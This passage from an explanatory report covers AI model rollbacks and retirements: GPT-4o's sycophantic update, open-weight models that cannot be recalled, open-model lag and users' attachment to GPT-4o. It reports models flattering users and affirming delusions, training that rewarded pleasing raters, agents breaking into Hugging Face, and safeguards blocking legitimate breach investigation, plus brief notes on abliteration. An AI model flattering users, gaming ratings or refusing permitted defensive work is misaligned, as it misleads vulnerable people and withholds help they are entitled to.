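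Code presents a similar problem once a team has merged it (accepted it into the main copy of a program). Version control, which records every change, lets the team remove faulty code later, but the team has to find it first, and other code may depend on it by then. Anthropic's 3% drop showed that Claude Code had become worse on average, but customers couldn't use that figure to work out which lines to check. On 23 April Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits, which gave them room to redo some work, but they had to find out for themselves what needed redoing.

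The longer a fault takes to find, the more faulty output remains after the rollback. In the earlier example, a canary handling 500,000 conversations a day would produce about 200 dangerous answers in the four days needed to detect the fault. If the provider released the same version to a service a hundred times larger and took 34 days to notice, the length of time Claude Code's reduced reasoning lasted, the version would produce about 170,000.

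## The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and rolled it back within days because it had made the model sycophantic. A sycophantic model flatters users and agrees with them even when they are wrong. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation OpenAI published on 29 April. The company published a longer explanation on 2 May, and together they give an unusually full account of how a developer released a faulty model and then withdrew it.

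### From release to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. It expected users to find the change subtle, so it published little about it. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported at the time that the update changed how GPT-4o saved memories and improved its answers in science and mathematics. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update had improved the model's intelligence and personality, but admitted that it "glazes too much" (slang for heaping on praise) and promised a fix.

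Users soon posted examples. VentureBeat (2025) described one who asked about a joke business selling excrement on a stick. ChatGPT called the idea genius and suggested investing $30,000. Another user pretended to have paranoid delusions, and the model praised their clarity. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article about the update, cites a Bloomberg report of someone who feigned an eating disorder and received affirmations celebrating hunger after asking for them. Several of these people were testing how far the model would go, and users tend to share the most absurd answers. The screenshots therefore show how bad the fault could get but not how often it occurred, and OpenAI gave no figure for that.

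OpenAI monitored feedback over the weekend and concluded by Sunday that it had to act. Late that night it changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm but could only be a stopgap. Joanne Jang, OpenAI's head of model behaviour, told Reddit users after the rollback that system prompts are too blunt to teach a model something like disagreeing gracefully.

On Monday 28 April, OpenAI started restoring the previous version. By then, the flattering version had been live for everyone for about three days, with the altered system prompt in place for the last of them. OpenAI says it spread the rollback over about 24 hours to keep the service stable.

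### How the update made the model flatter people

To update GPT-4o, OpenAI trains a base model on examples of good answers and then uses reinforcement learning. The model answers a prompt, OpenAI scores the answer, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The model's character depends heavily on how much weight each signal gets.

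The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down often points to a real mistake, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes the general danger that a model learns to suit the quirks of its raters, so that its answers look better without being better. The update also included more recent data and changes to memory, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial in its own test, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

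An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings score them 0.5 and 0.8. If user ratings make up a share *w* of the total score, the frank answer gets 0.7 − 0.2*w* and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.3*w*, so the flattering answer scores higher once *w* is above 0.4. A change that raises *w* from 0 to 0.15 leaves the frank answer well ahead, so engineers who test it separately see no problem. Three such changes bring *w* to 0.45, and the training now rewards flattery. Real updates are more complicated, since new data or a memory feature doesn't simply shift a weight.

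OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It didn't describe retraining the model without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the obvious way to check, so nobody outside the company can say how much each change contributed. The ratings signal is a plausible cause partly because it was new. Willison was surprised that OpenAI, which had collected the ratings for a couple of years, had apparently never trained on them in this way before. OpenAI also found cases where ChatGPT's memory feature made the flattery worse, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

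### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of questions before release, generally looked good for this update, but none of the tests in the release process measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published rules for its models discourage it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with users trying to cause harm. They also covered questions about suicide and health, but not cases such as a user with a bad business plan.

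OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. It compared their thumbs ratings, their preferences between paired answers and how much they used the model, and the results were positive. But OpenAI had just trained the model to earn a thumbs-up, so good ratings were weak evidence that its answers had improved. Later research suggests that a bigger test with the same measures would also have been positive. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* describes a Stanford study, published in *Science* in March 2026, whose 2,400 participants preferred flattering answers and became more convinced that they were right.

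The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who tried the model by hand and felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI trusted its numbers over their impressions and launched the update, which Willison considers the biggest mistake of the episode. But the warning was vague, since testers were more worried about tone and style and none explicitly reported sycophancy. Holding back every update that seemed odd to a tester would also hold back many harmless ones. The decision to launch was therefore easier to defend beforehand than it is now, although OpenAI had less excuse for lacking a test for sycophancy, a risk it already knew about.

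OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let volunteers try some versions early. It also said that problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, could now block a launch even when the A/B tests looked good. The company set no threshold for blocking a launch, so managers still decide how much weight to give a tester's concerns.

OpenAI's promise to announce even subtle updates is easier to check. It published a note in January 2026 when it made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing only the system prompt.

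### Why this rollback was easy

The previous version of GPT-4o had served all of ChatGPT until 24 April, so OpenAI knew that version could handle the load and did not have to retrain anything. Users kept the same product under the same name. Businesses that had pinned a snapshot in the API did not get the update. OpenAI probably lost little income, since subscribers could keep using GPT-4o.

The rollback also undid the update's improvements, such as better answers in science. Jang said some users had liked the outgoing, emoji-filled version, especially for brainstorming and design, but they had used it for less than a week, so probably few had come to depend on it.

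It also helped that a single screenshot could show the fault, which was not true of the subtler declines in Claude. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, argued that people were talking about sycophancy only because GPT-4o was so bad at it. He expected later models to flatter more skilfully. If he is right, users will rate such a model highly and won't complain, so the developer might see no reason to restore the old version even if it is ready to run.

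### Sycophancy after the rollback

OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced but gave no sycophancy score for it or for the version it had removed. Outsiders began to build their own tests, and VentureBeat mentions one by the developer Tim Duffy, syco-bench, which compares different models. *OpenAI removes access to sycophancy-prone GPT-4o model* (Silberling, 2026) reported that GPT-4o was still the company's highest-scoring model for sycophancy when OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026. The April version had been gone for more than nine months by then, so the ranking probably applies to other versions of GPT-4o. It suggests that the rollback brought back a milder form of the problem, though it doesn't show how far GPT-4o scored above the other models.

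OpenAI has published a clearer figure for a related fault in GPT-5. In October 2025 it updated the model to respond better to people in distress, with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the update cut the number of answers that fell short of the company's standard by 65–80%. This is the company's own figure and covers conversations in which agreement can be most dangerous, so it is weak evidence about everyday flattery. OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (August 2026) addresses the original complaint more closely, stating that the updated model offers a correction when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful.

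The Stanford study independently compared 11 models from different companies, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It found that, when given personal dilemmas, the models took the user's side 49% more often than people did. If people sided with the user in 40 cases out of 100, for example, the models would do so in about 60. Human advice is only a rough standard, since people can also be too harsh. Still, a gap this wide across so many models suggests that the problem lies in how companies generally train chatbots, which a company can't fix by going back one version.

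### The GPT-6 Luna update

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI updated GPT-6 Luna in another attempt to reduce flattery. According to Tom's Guide, the company wanted fewer of the compliments and encouraging phrases that often came before the useful part of an answer. The update reached people on the Free and Go plans and those using ChatGPT without an account. Plus and Pro subscribers get this version only after they use up their messages with the main model.

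As the previous section described, the new version makes more factual errors than the one from 7 October. Infobae reports that OpenAI disclosed this in an addendum to Luna's system card, the technical report it publishes with each model. The addendum shows the error rates only in a chart, but it gives exact scores for OpenAI's health tests, which also appear in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for the 7 October version.

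| Measure | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard (more difficult questions) | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average length of answer, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

The largest drop is on the difficult health questions, where the score fell by about 16%. Shorter answers leave things out, but OpenAI adjusts the main HealthBench score for length, which should already allow for some of that. The fall on MentalHealthBench is unlikely to be due to chance. The new version's score has a standard error (the typical variation due to chance) of about 0.97 points. If the old score had the same standard error, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and the score fell by 3.05 points, more than twice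 that.

The factual error rates need more caution. OpenAI tested GPT-6's factuality on real conversations in which users had flagged a mistake, according to Help Net Security's launch coverage, *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026). If the six measures in the addendum use the same method, they show which version does worse on questions that tend to produce errors, and ordinary answers are probably wrong less often. The new version still does better than the August model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so a free user is better off than in September but worse off than in mid-October.

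OpenAI was more open about this update than about the one in April 2025, since it published the decline in accuracy on the day of the release. But according to Infobae, the AI news site Mixed pointed out that the release note gave no sample conversations or comparative results for the reduction in flattery. Without them, readers can't judge whether the reduction was worth the loss of accuracy. In 2025, Jang had described a similar side effect of OpenAI's early attempts to reduce false statements, which produced models that hedged compulsively.

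OpenAI could probably restore the 7 October version of Luna about as easily as it restored GPT-4o, but users are much less likely to demand it. Anyone can recognise excessive praise, but a person who asks a health question usually can't judge the response and may never learn that the answer they got was wrong.

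## Weights that cannot be recalled

OpenAI could undo its GPT-4o update because every ChatGPT conversation ran on servers it controlled. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up that control and usually doesn't know who has a copy.

### How copies spread and change

Some people who download a model repost it elsewhere, and one repost is enough to keep it in circulation. Suppose 500 people download a model before the developer removes it, and each has a 1% chance of reposting it. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

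People also change the weights by fine-tuning a model or merging it with another. A fine-tuned version keeps most of what the original model learned. The simplest way to merge two models is to average each weight in one with the matching weight in the other, which tends to work when both descend from the same original. The merged model may inherit a fault from either one without any sign of it in its name. A hosting site can find exact copies of a file by comparing digital fingerprints, but this misses altered versions because changing a single weight changes the fingerprint.

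Some changes remove a model's safety training, which is called abliteration. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* contrasts open models with Claude, which some people had used in ways that could help develop biological weapons. Anthropic could ban their accounts partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. The developer of an open-weight model doesn't see what people ask it and has no account to ban.

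A licence doesn't restore the developer's control, because people can run the model even if they ignore the terms. Many open-weight models come with a permissive licence, such as the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy the files and pass them on. If the developer later takes down the model's page, people who already have copies can generally keep relying on the terms they received.

### Four attempts to take weights back

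On 24 February 2023 Meta offered LLaMA, a family of language models, to researchers who applied for access and accepted a noncommercial licence. A week later someone posted a link to all the weights on the forum 4chan, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which users' computers pass pieces of a file to one another, so Meta had no central server to shut down.

People soon put copies on GitHub, a site for sharing code, and on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Meta sent takedown requests. Vice quoted one that described a copy on GitHub as copyright infringement, and reported that the copy was offline. But CyberScoop found several torrents, and someone had proposed that Meta's own GitHub page link to one.

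OSAI Index's *WizardLM* records that researchers at Microsoft and Peking University had built WizardLM on the smallest LLaMA model by April 2023. They may have obtained the weights with Meta's permission, so WizardLM isn't necessarily a product of the leak. But even if Meta had recovered every copy of LLaMA, much of it would have survived in WizardLM.

Microsoft had the same problem a year later with WizardLM-2, which its researchers published on 15 April 2024 and deleted within hours. They had skipped a required test for toxic output. Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024) relays an account that a safety board at Microsoft must approve every model before publication. The researchers apologised for the removal and promised to release the model again after the test.

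Several people had already downloaded WizardLM-2 and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, 404 Media reported. The hosting company OctoAI, which was offering it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", left it up after Microsoft's withdrawal and ran its own toxicity test. Deleting WizardLM-2 cost Microsoft very little, but anyone who wanted the untested model could still get it.

In December 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* identified hundreds of known images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 and other models. The dataset's creators released a cleaned version eight months later, but cleaning a dataset does not change models already trained on it. David Thiel, who wrote the report, therefore called for the withdrawal of models that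 could still produce such images.

Runway made Stable Diffusion 1.5 with funding from Stability AI. It removed the model from Hugging Face on 29 August 2024, according to The Star's *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* (2024). Runway called this a planned deprecation of research models that it no longer actively maintained. The removal covered only Runway's own page. Civitai, another hosting site, had also been offering the model, according to AI Incident Database's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), and both Hugging Face and Civitai carried models derived from it.

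The removal of Stable Diffusion v1.5 from Runway's page affected people whose software downloaded the weights from there each time it ran. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5" taken down*, the user muhammad-mujtaba-ai warned others that the page was gone and told them to use a different one. Anyone who had saved a copy of the model to make abusive images could still use it.

In 2025 Microsoft withdrew another model, VibeVoice-TTS, which turns a script into up to 90 minutes of speech with as many as four speakers. Microsoft released it on 25 August and removed the code on 5 September because, according to its *VibeVoice* (2025), people had used the model in ways "inconsistent with the stated intent". Someone had copied the weights of the largest version the day before the removal. In May 2026 that version was still available under the original MIT licence through *vibevoice-models*, a collection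 of copies. By then volunteers had also written code for adapting the model to new voices, so users could do more with it than when Microsoft withdrew it.

The same collection lists protections that Microsoft had added to VibeVoice, including a spoken disclaimer, a hidden watermark and a log of requests, and states that all of them are built into the weights. That can't be true of the log, because Microsoft receives no record when someone runs a copy on their own computer. A user can also cut the disclaimer out of a recording. The withdrawal was only partial, since Microsoft still offers the weights of a smaller version on Hugging Face.

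### What a developer or host can still do

A hosting site can remove a model's page, which stops people who would have found the model only by browsing, but it has to remove pages one at a time. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that Hugging Face had removed one model marketed for cyberattacks. In July the site hosted over 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safety limits, and many were still there in November. Many of these models may have harmless uses, such as writing violent fiction, which makes a blanket removal harder to justify.

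Removing a model from cloud services cuts off more of its users when the model is very large, because few people own machines that can run it. Companies such as Together and Fireworks run open models for paying customers. If they all dropped a very large model, most of its users would lose practical access, though organisations with their own servers would not. The developer would have to persuade each company separately, and couldn't force them to comply under a permissive licence. A cloud company can also keep the model but log requests and block harmful ones, which restores some of the oversight the developer gave up by releasing the weights.

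Most people abandon an old model once a better one is available. RedMonk (2026) found that a small Llama model from July 2023 scored 15% on a set of primary-school maths problems, while a Granite model of similar size from May 2026 scored 93%. But people who want an old model for its lack of safeguards aren't drawn to a better one. ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say* described Stable Diffusion 1.5 as an older, lightly filtered version, yet Stanford had found it was the most popular model for generating explicit images.

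Legal action works against people and companies that a court can identify. Meta had a copyright claim over LLaMA because its licence restricted who could use the model. Microsoft probably had no such claim against people who copied VibeVoice under the MIT licence. A government can ban distribution whatever the licence permits, and the United States was considering a ban on open-weight models in the summer of 2026. A ban would bind hosting sites and businesses, but officials would still have to find private copies.

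The developer has much more control before it publishes the weights. It can host a model first, watch for faults and release the weights later. The Chinese company Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, though not necessarily for safety reasons. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reported test scores for the model in late October 2026. At that point, Moonshot had promised to release the full weights by 4 November. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* confirmed that they were out by mid-November. A few weeks of hosted use would expose an obvious fault like GPT-4o's flattery, but perhaps not one as subtle as the declines in Claude Code.

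### Why some users want weights nobody can take back

Being unable to recall a model's weights frustrates its developer but protects its users. A researcher who keeps a copy can repeat an experiment years later, and a business can keep using a version it has tested instead of switching when the provider decides. Customers could do nothing about the suspension of Claude Fable 5, but a company running an open model on its own servers could not have lost access to it that way.

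Hugging Face benefited from this independence in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. The company tried to investigate with Claude models, but their safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. Hugging Face used open-weight models instead, including the Chinese model GLM-5.2 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach*).

That month more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies acknowledged that the models carry risks, but argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. Several signatories have a commercial interest, because they sell the chips or cloud services that open models run on. The Hugging Face case still supports their argument, because the safeguards on the closed models hindered a victim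 trying to understand an attack.

These benefits go only to people who keep a copy of the weights and have somewhere to run it. The users whose software depended on Runway's page hadn't checked whether it would stay up and had no control over that. Each user of open weights also has to install any safety fix themselves, and the developer can't make them do so.

Publishing weights permanently sometimes harms people who never chose to use the model. Scatter Lab could promise to destroy its Luda model, which it had trained on private messages, because it controlled the model. If it had published the weights, the people who wrote those messages could not have had the model destroyed. The children whose abuse appears in Stable Diffusion's training data cannot have that model destroyed, because its weights were published.

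### How soon open models catch up

Even if a developer never publishes a model's weights, other companies may later release an open model that can do the same things. Epoch AI, a research institute, measures how far open models trail closed ones with an index that combines scores from many tests. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a similar index to cyber skills alone. The British government's AI Security Institute ran its own tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. The newest count is in Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which gives the number of days open models took to reach earlier frontier scores.

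| Source | Models compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, January 2023 to October 2025 | Three months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | Four months |
| AISI | Cyber skills, most of 2025 | Six to ten months |
| AISI | Cyber skills, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Four to seven months |
| Barry | Cyber skills, GLM-5.3 | Six to seven months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |
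| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, December 2026 | 177 days |

Epoch's four months is a generous figure for open models. Epoch counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed model if the closed model isn't significantly better, given the uncertainty in both scores. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the average lag rose to six months. Epoch also warns that closed companies don't always release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests, which their developers can't practise on. ITHome reported that when the testing company Artificial Analysis moved most of its index to private questions or hidden answers, the gap between the best open model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12, though the company also changed the mix of tasks.

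The wait that matters for a withdrawal can be longer than Epoch's figure, because Epoch starts counting when a better closed model overtakes the old one rather than when the old one launches. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored slightly above GPT-5, which OpenAI had launched more than eight months earlier. If OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-5 in its first week because of one of its capabilities, the public might have waited most of a year for an open model with the same overall score.

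The lag also varies by ability. Moonshot says its open model Kimi K3 did better than Claude Fable 5 at rebuilding software projects from scratch. But The Decoder reported that British and American government testers found Kimi K3 far behind the leading US models on offensive cyber tasks. The testers measured how far each model got in exploiting 41 known flaws in Chrome's code engine. A government that withdrew a model over its cyber skills would therefore gain more time than the general figures suggest.

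Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in late November 2026 that the lag could grow to nine months for Chinese companies, which make many of the leading open models. They have less access to advanced chips, and American companies have made distillation (training one model on another's answers) harder. Withdrawing a hosted model would stop competitors from collecting more of its answers, but they could still train on the ones they already had.

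Open models matter much less when a developer withdraws a model for a fault that few people would want to copy, such as GPT-4o's excessive flattery. If the reason is a dangerous ability, withdrawal mainly delays access to it until an open model can do the same. The suspension of Fable 5 lasted 19 days, so an equivalent open model was unlikely to appear before Anthropic restored it. A permanent withdrawal would have given defenders some months to repair the weaknesses that such a model could exploit. AISI warns that defenders have less time as open models catch up faster, according to The Decoder.

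## Retiring a model that users are attached to

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025 but restored it within days because some users had become attached to it. It went through with a second removal in February 2026, despite even more protests from users.

### August 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and made it ChatGPT's default model. At the same time, it removed GPT-4o and other older models for most users without warning. Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, longer than any other model except the one ChatGPT launched with. OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration, which suggests that the company didn't expect many people to be upset by its removal.

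Complaints soon filled the ChatGPT forum on Reddit. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes people whose workflows had broken and others who felt they had lost someone. In one post with 10,000 upvotes, a user credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. By Sunday, Sam Altman had announced GPT-4o's return. He admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for their work had been a mistake, and wrote that users seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier technologies.

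OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, and not on all paid plans at the same time. One person wrote on X that they had lost "Solace", their name for the model, because they were stuck on a workplace account that didn't have it. OpenAI could probably restore the model so quickly because it was still running it for API customers.

### February 2026

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It removed the model on 13 February, along with several others, including the original GPT-5. Users kept their old conversations, but newer models answered any further messages. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) said GPT-4o was probably gone for good this time.

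Organisations had longer to adjust than individual subscribers, who got no extension. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, customers on the Business, Enterprise and Edu plans could use GPT-4o in custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT set up for a particular task) until 3 April. Administrators can also switch on any older models still available during a transition, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

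GPT-4o also stayed in the API, but Wu points out that on 17 February OpenAI removed "chatgpt-4o-latest", the API name for the version used in ChatGPT. The newest fixed snapshot was from November 2024, and OpenAI had kept updating the ChatGPT version after that. After the removal, a user could still pay for API access and set up a chat program, but would have been talking to an older GPT-4o.

### What users said they had lost

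*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English posts on X that carried the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read and coded every post. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, and about 27% described an attachment to it, for example as a friend. Almost half of the posts about work also expressed attachment. These percentages are a poor guide to ChatGPT's users in general, because the posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had used a protest hashtag, and people may exaggerate their feelings when they write for an audience.

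Wu followed the same hashtag until the end of March 2026 and collected 61,846 original posts from 6,270 accounts in 38 languages. Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, to sort the posts into categories. Wu has so far checked this sorting on a sample of 200 posts, using one human coder and five models, and only for the reasons people gave for keeping GPT-4o. Agreement on the main reasons was fairly good, but the exact percentages could still change.

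Judging by the posts, people come to depend on one model in several ways. Those who used GPT-4o for work had learned which instructions it followed well and built routines around its answers. They might have to learn all this again with a newer model, even one that scored higher on every test. One person Lai quotes called the sudden loss of GPT-4o a huge blow to their creative business.

Other users had named the model and knew it as a consistent character. "Without the 4o, he's not Rui," one wrote. The account and the old conversations were still there, but for this person Rui existed only when GPT-4o was answering. Lai thinks this explains why so few posts discussed moving to another company's model. Only 2.3% of the posts in Wu's collection were mainly about alternatives, though people who had found one would also have had little reason to keep posting under #keep4o. By contrast, when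 the companion app Soulmate closed, some of its users tried to recreate their companions on other services, which makes sense only if they thought a companion could be the same on another service.

A shared history strengthens both kinds of dependence. Wu found that 63% of the posts that cited GPT-4o's personal support or a history of working together also cited trust or the continuity of a relationship. OpenAI could give a newer model the text of that history, but the new model would still respond in its own style. A user who had spent a year writing a novel with GPT-4o might feel that they had a new co-author, even if they had kept every draft.

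Many users were also angry that OpenAI had given them no choice. Psychologists use the term reactance for the tendency to resist when someone takes away a freedom you thought you had. Lai tested this by searching the posts for words about lost choice and for demands about rights, consent or a say in the decision. Such demands appeared in 27.7% of the posts that mentioned lost choice and 14.9% of the others. Expressions of grief or betrayal were not significantly more common in posts that mentioned lost choice.

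Lai concludes that the loss of choice helped turn private complaints into a collective protest, but the evidence is weak. Lai's percentages imply that only about 83 of the 1,482 posts mentioned lost choice, although the word search missed some. The link also depends largely on 31 posts with strong words such as "forced" or "imposed", 16 of which made demands about rights. In 41 posts with milder wording, such demands were no more common than in the rest. Someone who writes that a company forced a change on them is likely to mention their rights in the same post anyway, so the pattern doesn't show which complaint came first.

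Wu's larger collection gives better evidence that users cared about how OpenAI made the decision. In 46% of the posts that made a demand, users wanted the company to explain itself or take responsibility, while in 42% they wanted GPT-4o to stay or come back. Users asked for compensation or a similar remedy in only 1%. In about 13%, they objected to people calling GPT-4o's users addicted or delusional. An OpenAI employee had added to the bad feeling in November 2025 by posting that he hoped the model "dies soon".

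A further 3.5% of these posts asked for lasting access, including through open weights. Publishing the weights would have ended OpenAI's control over a model known for flattering people, which some users relied on when they were depressed.

Reactions may also have differed by language. Naito (2025), in *The GPT-4o Shock*, compared 74 Japanese and 76 English posts from 8 and 9 August 2025. Attachment appeared in 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English ones, while the English posts contained more jokes, insults and criticism of the company. Naito attributes the difference to a Japanese tendency to see the self through relationships with others, but did not test this. The difference is large even for a small sample. But one person coded the posts with help from GPT-5, almost a third of the English posts fitted none of the main categories, and the kinds of people who post about ChatGPT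 on X may differ between the two languages.

### Whether the newer models were less empathetic

Many protesters said GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested this claim with 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and loneliness. They ran each conversation five times on each of three OpenAI models. An automated system scored each of the 2,100 answers from 1 to 10.

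| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the newer models recognised crises more often. In a conversation with a distressed 17-year-old who had a history of self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis fell to 3.6 in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. However, GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that was rated as risky. In the conversation about panic attacks, it scored 7.64 for avoiding unsafe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o.

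The study is weak evidence that users were wrong about the change. All three models scored close to 9 for empathy, which left little room for a difference to appear. No clinician checked the scores, and the scoring system belongs to a company that one of the authors founded. The study also tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller model than the GPT-5 that subscribers got. Most importantly, the models had no record of the user at the start of each conversation, so the study can't show whether a person who had talked to GPT-4o every day for a year would find its replacement colder.

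Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o seemed warmer because its answers varied more and people remembered the best ones. But o4-mini's empathy scores varied even more, and it had no comparable following. They say this is because few people used o4-mini for personal conversations, which is plausible, but their test can't confirm it.

The crisis scores are more useful for judging whether OpenAI should have kept GPT-4o. Users can tell whether they like a model's tone, but someone in distress can't easily notice when it misses a warning sign. Protesters could therefore be right about what they lost and still be safer with the newer model, if the scores reflect how the models behave in real conversations.

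### How many people chose GPT-4o

According to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day by January 2026. Many news reports put this at 800,000 people, which is 0.1% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users. OpenAI gave no headcount in its announcement and did not say which group of users the percentage referred to. If it meant daily users, the number would be lower.

OpenAI's decisions also helped keep the percentage low. Since August 2025, only paying users had been able to choose GPT-4o, and they had to select it instead of the default. If 5% of all users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. A daily figure leaves out people who went back to GPT-4o once a week for one kind of task.

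But some of the people who chose GPT-4o every day were probably just used to it and could switch without much trouble. Most daily users didn't join the public campaign. Even if all 6,270 accounts in Wu's collection belonged to daily users, they would make up less than 1% of the 800,000. Those accounts posted almost ten times each on average, so a small group can look much bigger on social media than it is. The group's size also doesn't measure how much each member lost, but it mattered a great deal to OpenAI, because the company would have kept nearly all of its customers even if every one of these users had cancelled.

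### Why the February retirement held

Users officially had 15 days to prepare for GPT-4o's retirement, but in practice they had about six months. When OpenAI first withdrew the model in August 2025, users found out when it was missing. That attempt showed that the company wanted to retire GPT-4o, and after the reversal subscribers could try its successors while they still had the old model. People who used GPT-4o for work could move one task at a time.

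OpenAI also changed the newer models to suit these users better. It said that their feedback had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that people could now choose a style such as "Friendly" and adjust how warm or enthusiastic ChatGPT was. A week before the retirement notice, it had made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. According to its release notes, however, it updated the model again on 10 February, three days before the retirement, to give it a more measured tone.

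None of this satisfied the campaigners. Wu found that posting under #keep4o peaked around the February retirement, at a higher level than in August 2025, and stayed high for some time. OpenAI went ahead anyway. A likely reason the retirement held is that OpenAI could now more easily ignore the protest, since most customers had moved on and those who remained had received a warning. The company may also have been more determined to remove GPT-4o by then because it faced lawsuits over harm to users. With only two attempts to compare, it's impossible to say how much each factor mattered.

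Naito argues that attachment shortens the period in which a developer or regulator can still change a model without a serious backlash. The study covers only the first two days of the protest, so it can't show how long such a backlash constrains a company. In GPT-4o's case, the backlash delayed the retirement by about six months. The delay also meant that OpenAI kept offering a model that scored higher for sycophancy than its others. The company reduced some of the risk by sending sensitive conversations to other models, which annoyed many of the same users.

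The February retirement is also poor evidence that OpenAI could withdraw a popular model in an emergency. OpenAI could give notice and improve the replacement first because nothing forced it to act quickly. If it found a dangerous fault in a model that people were attached to, it would have to remove the model as abruptly as it removed GPT-4o in August 2025. Platformer called for several months' notice before any removal, except when there was a risk of catastrophic harm. Users might accept an emergency removal more readily if OpenAI could explain the danger, but the GPT-4o case doesn't show whether they would.

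### Two generations back

OpenAI has since made retirement routine. In late November 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-5.6 Sol from ChatGPT on 23 December and generally retire models that are two generations back. TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model’s demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that retiring older models frees computing capacity so more people can use its better ones. OpenAI had removed GPT-5.5 in October, about four weeks after Infobae's *ChatGPT cambia por completo* (2026) reported the plan.

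| Model removed from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5, June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3, August 2026 | 90 days |
| GPT-5.5, October 2026 | About four weeks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, December 2026 | About a month |

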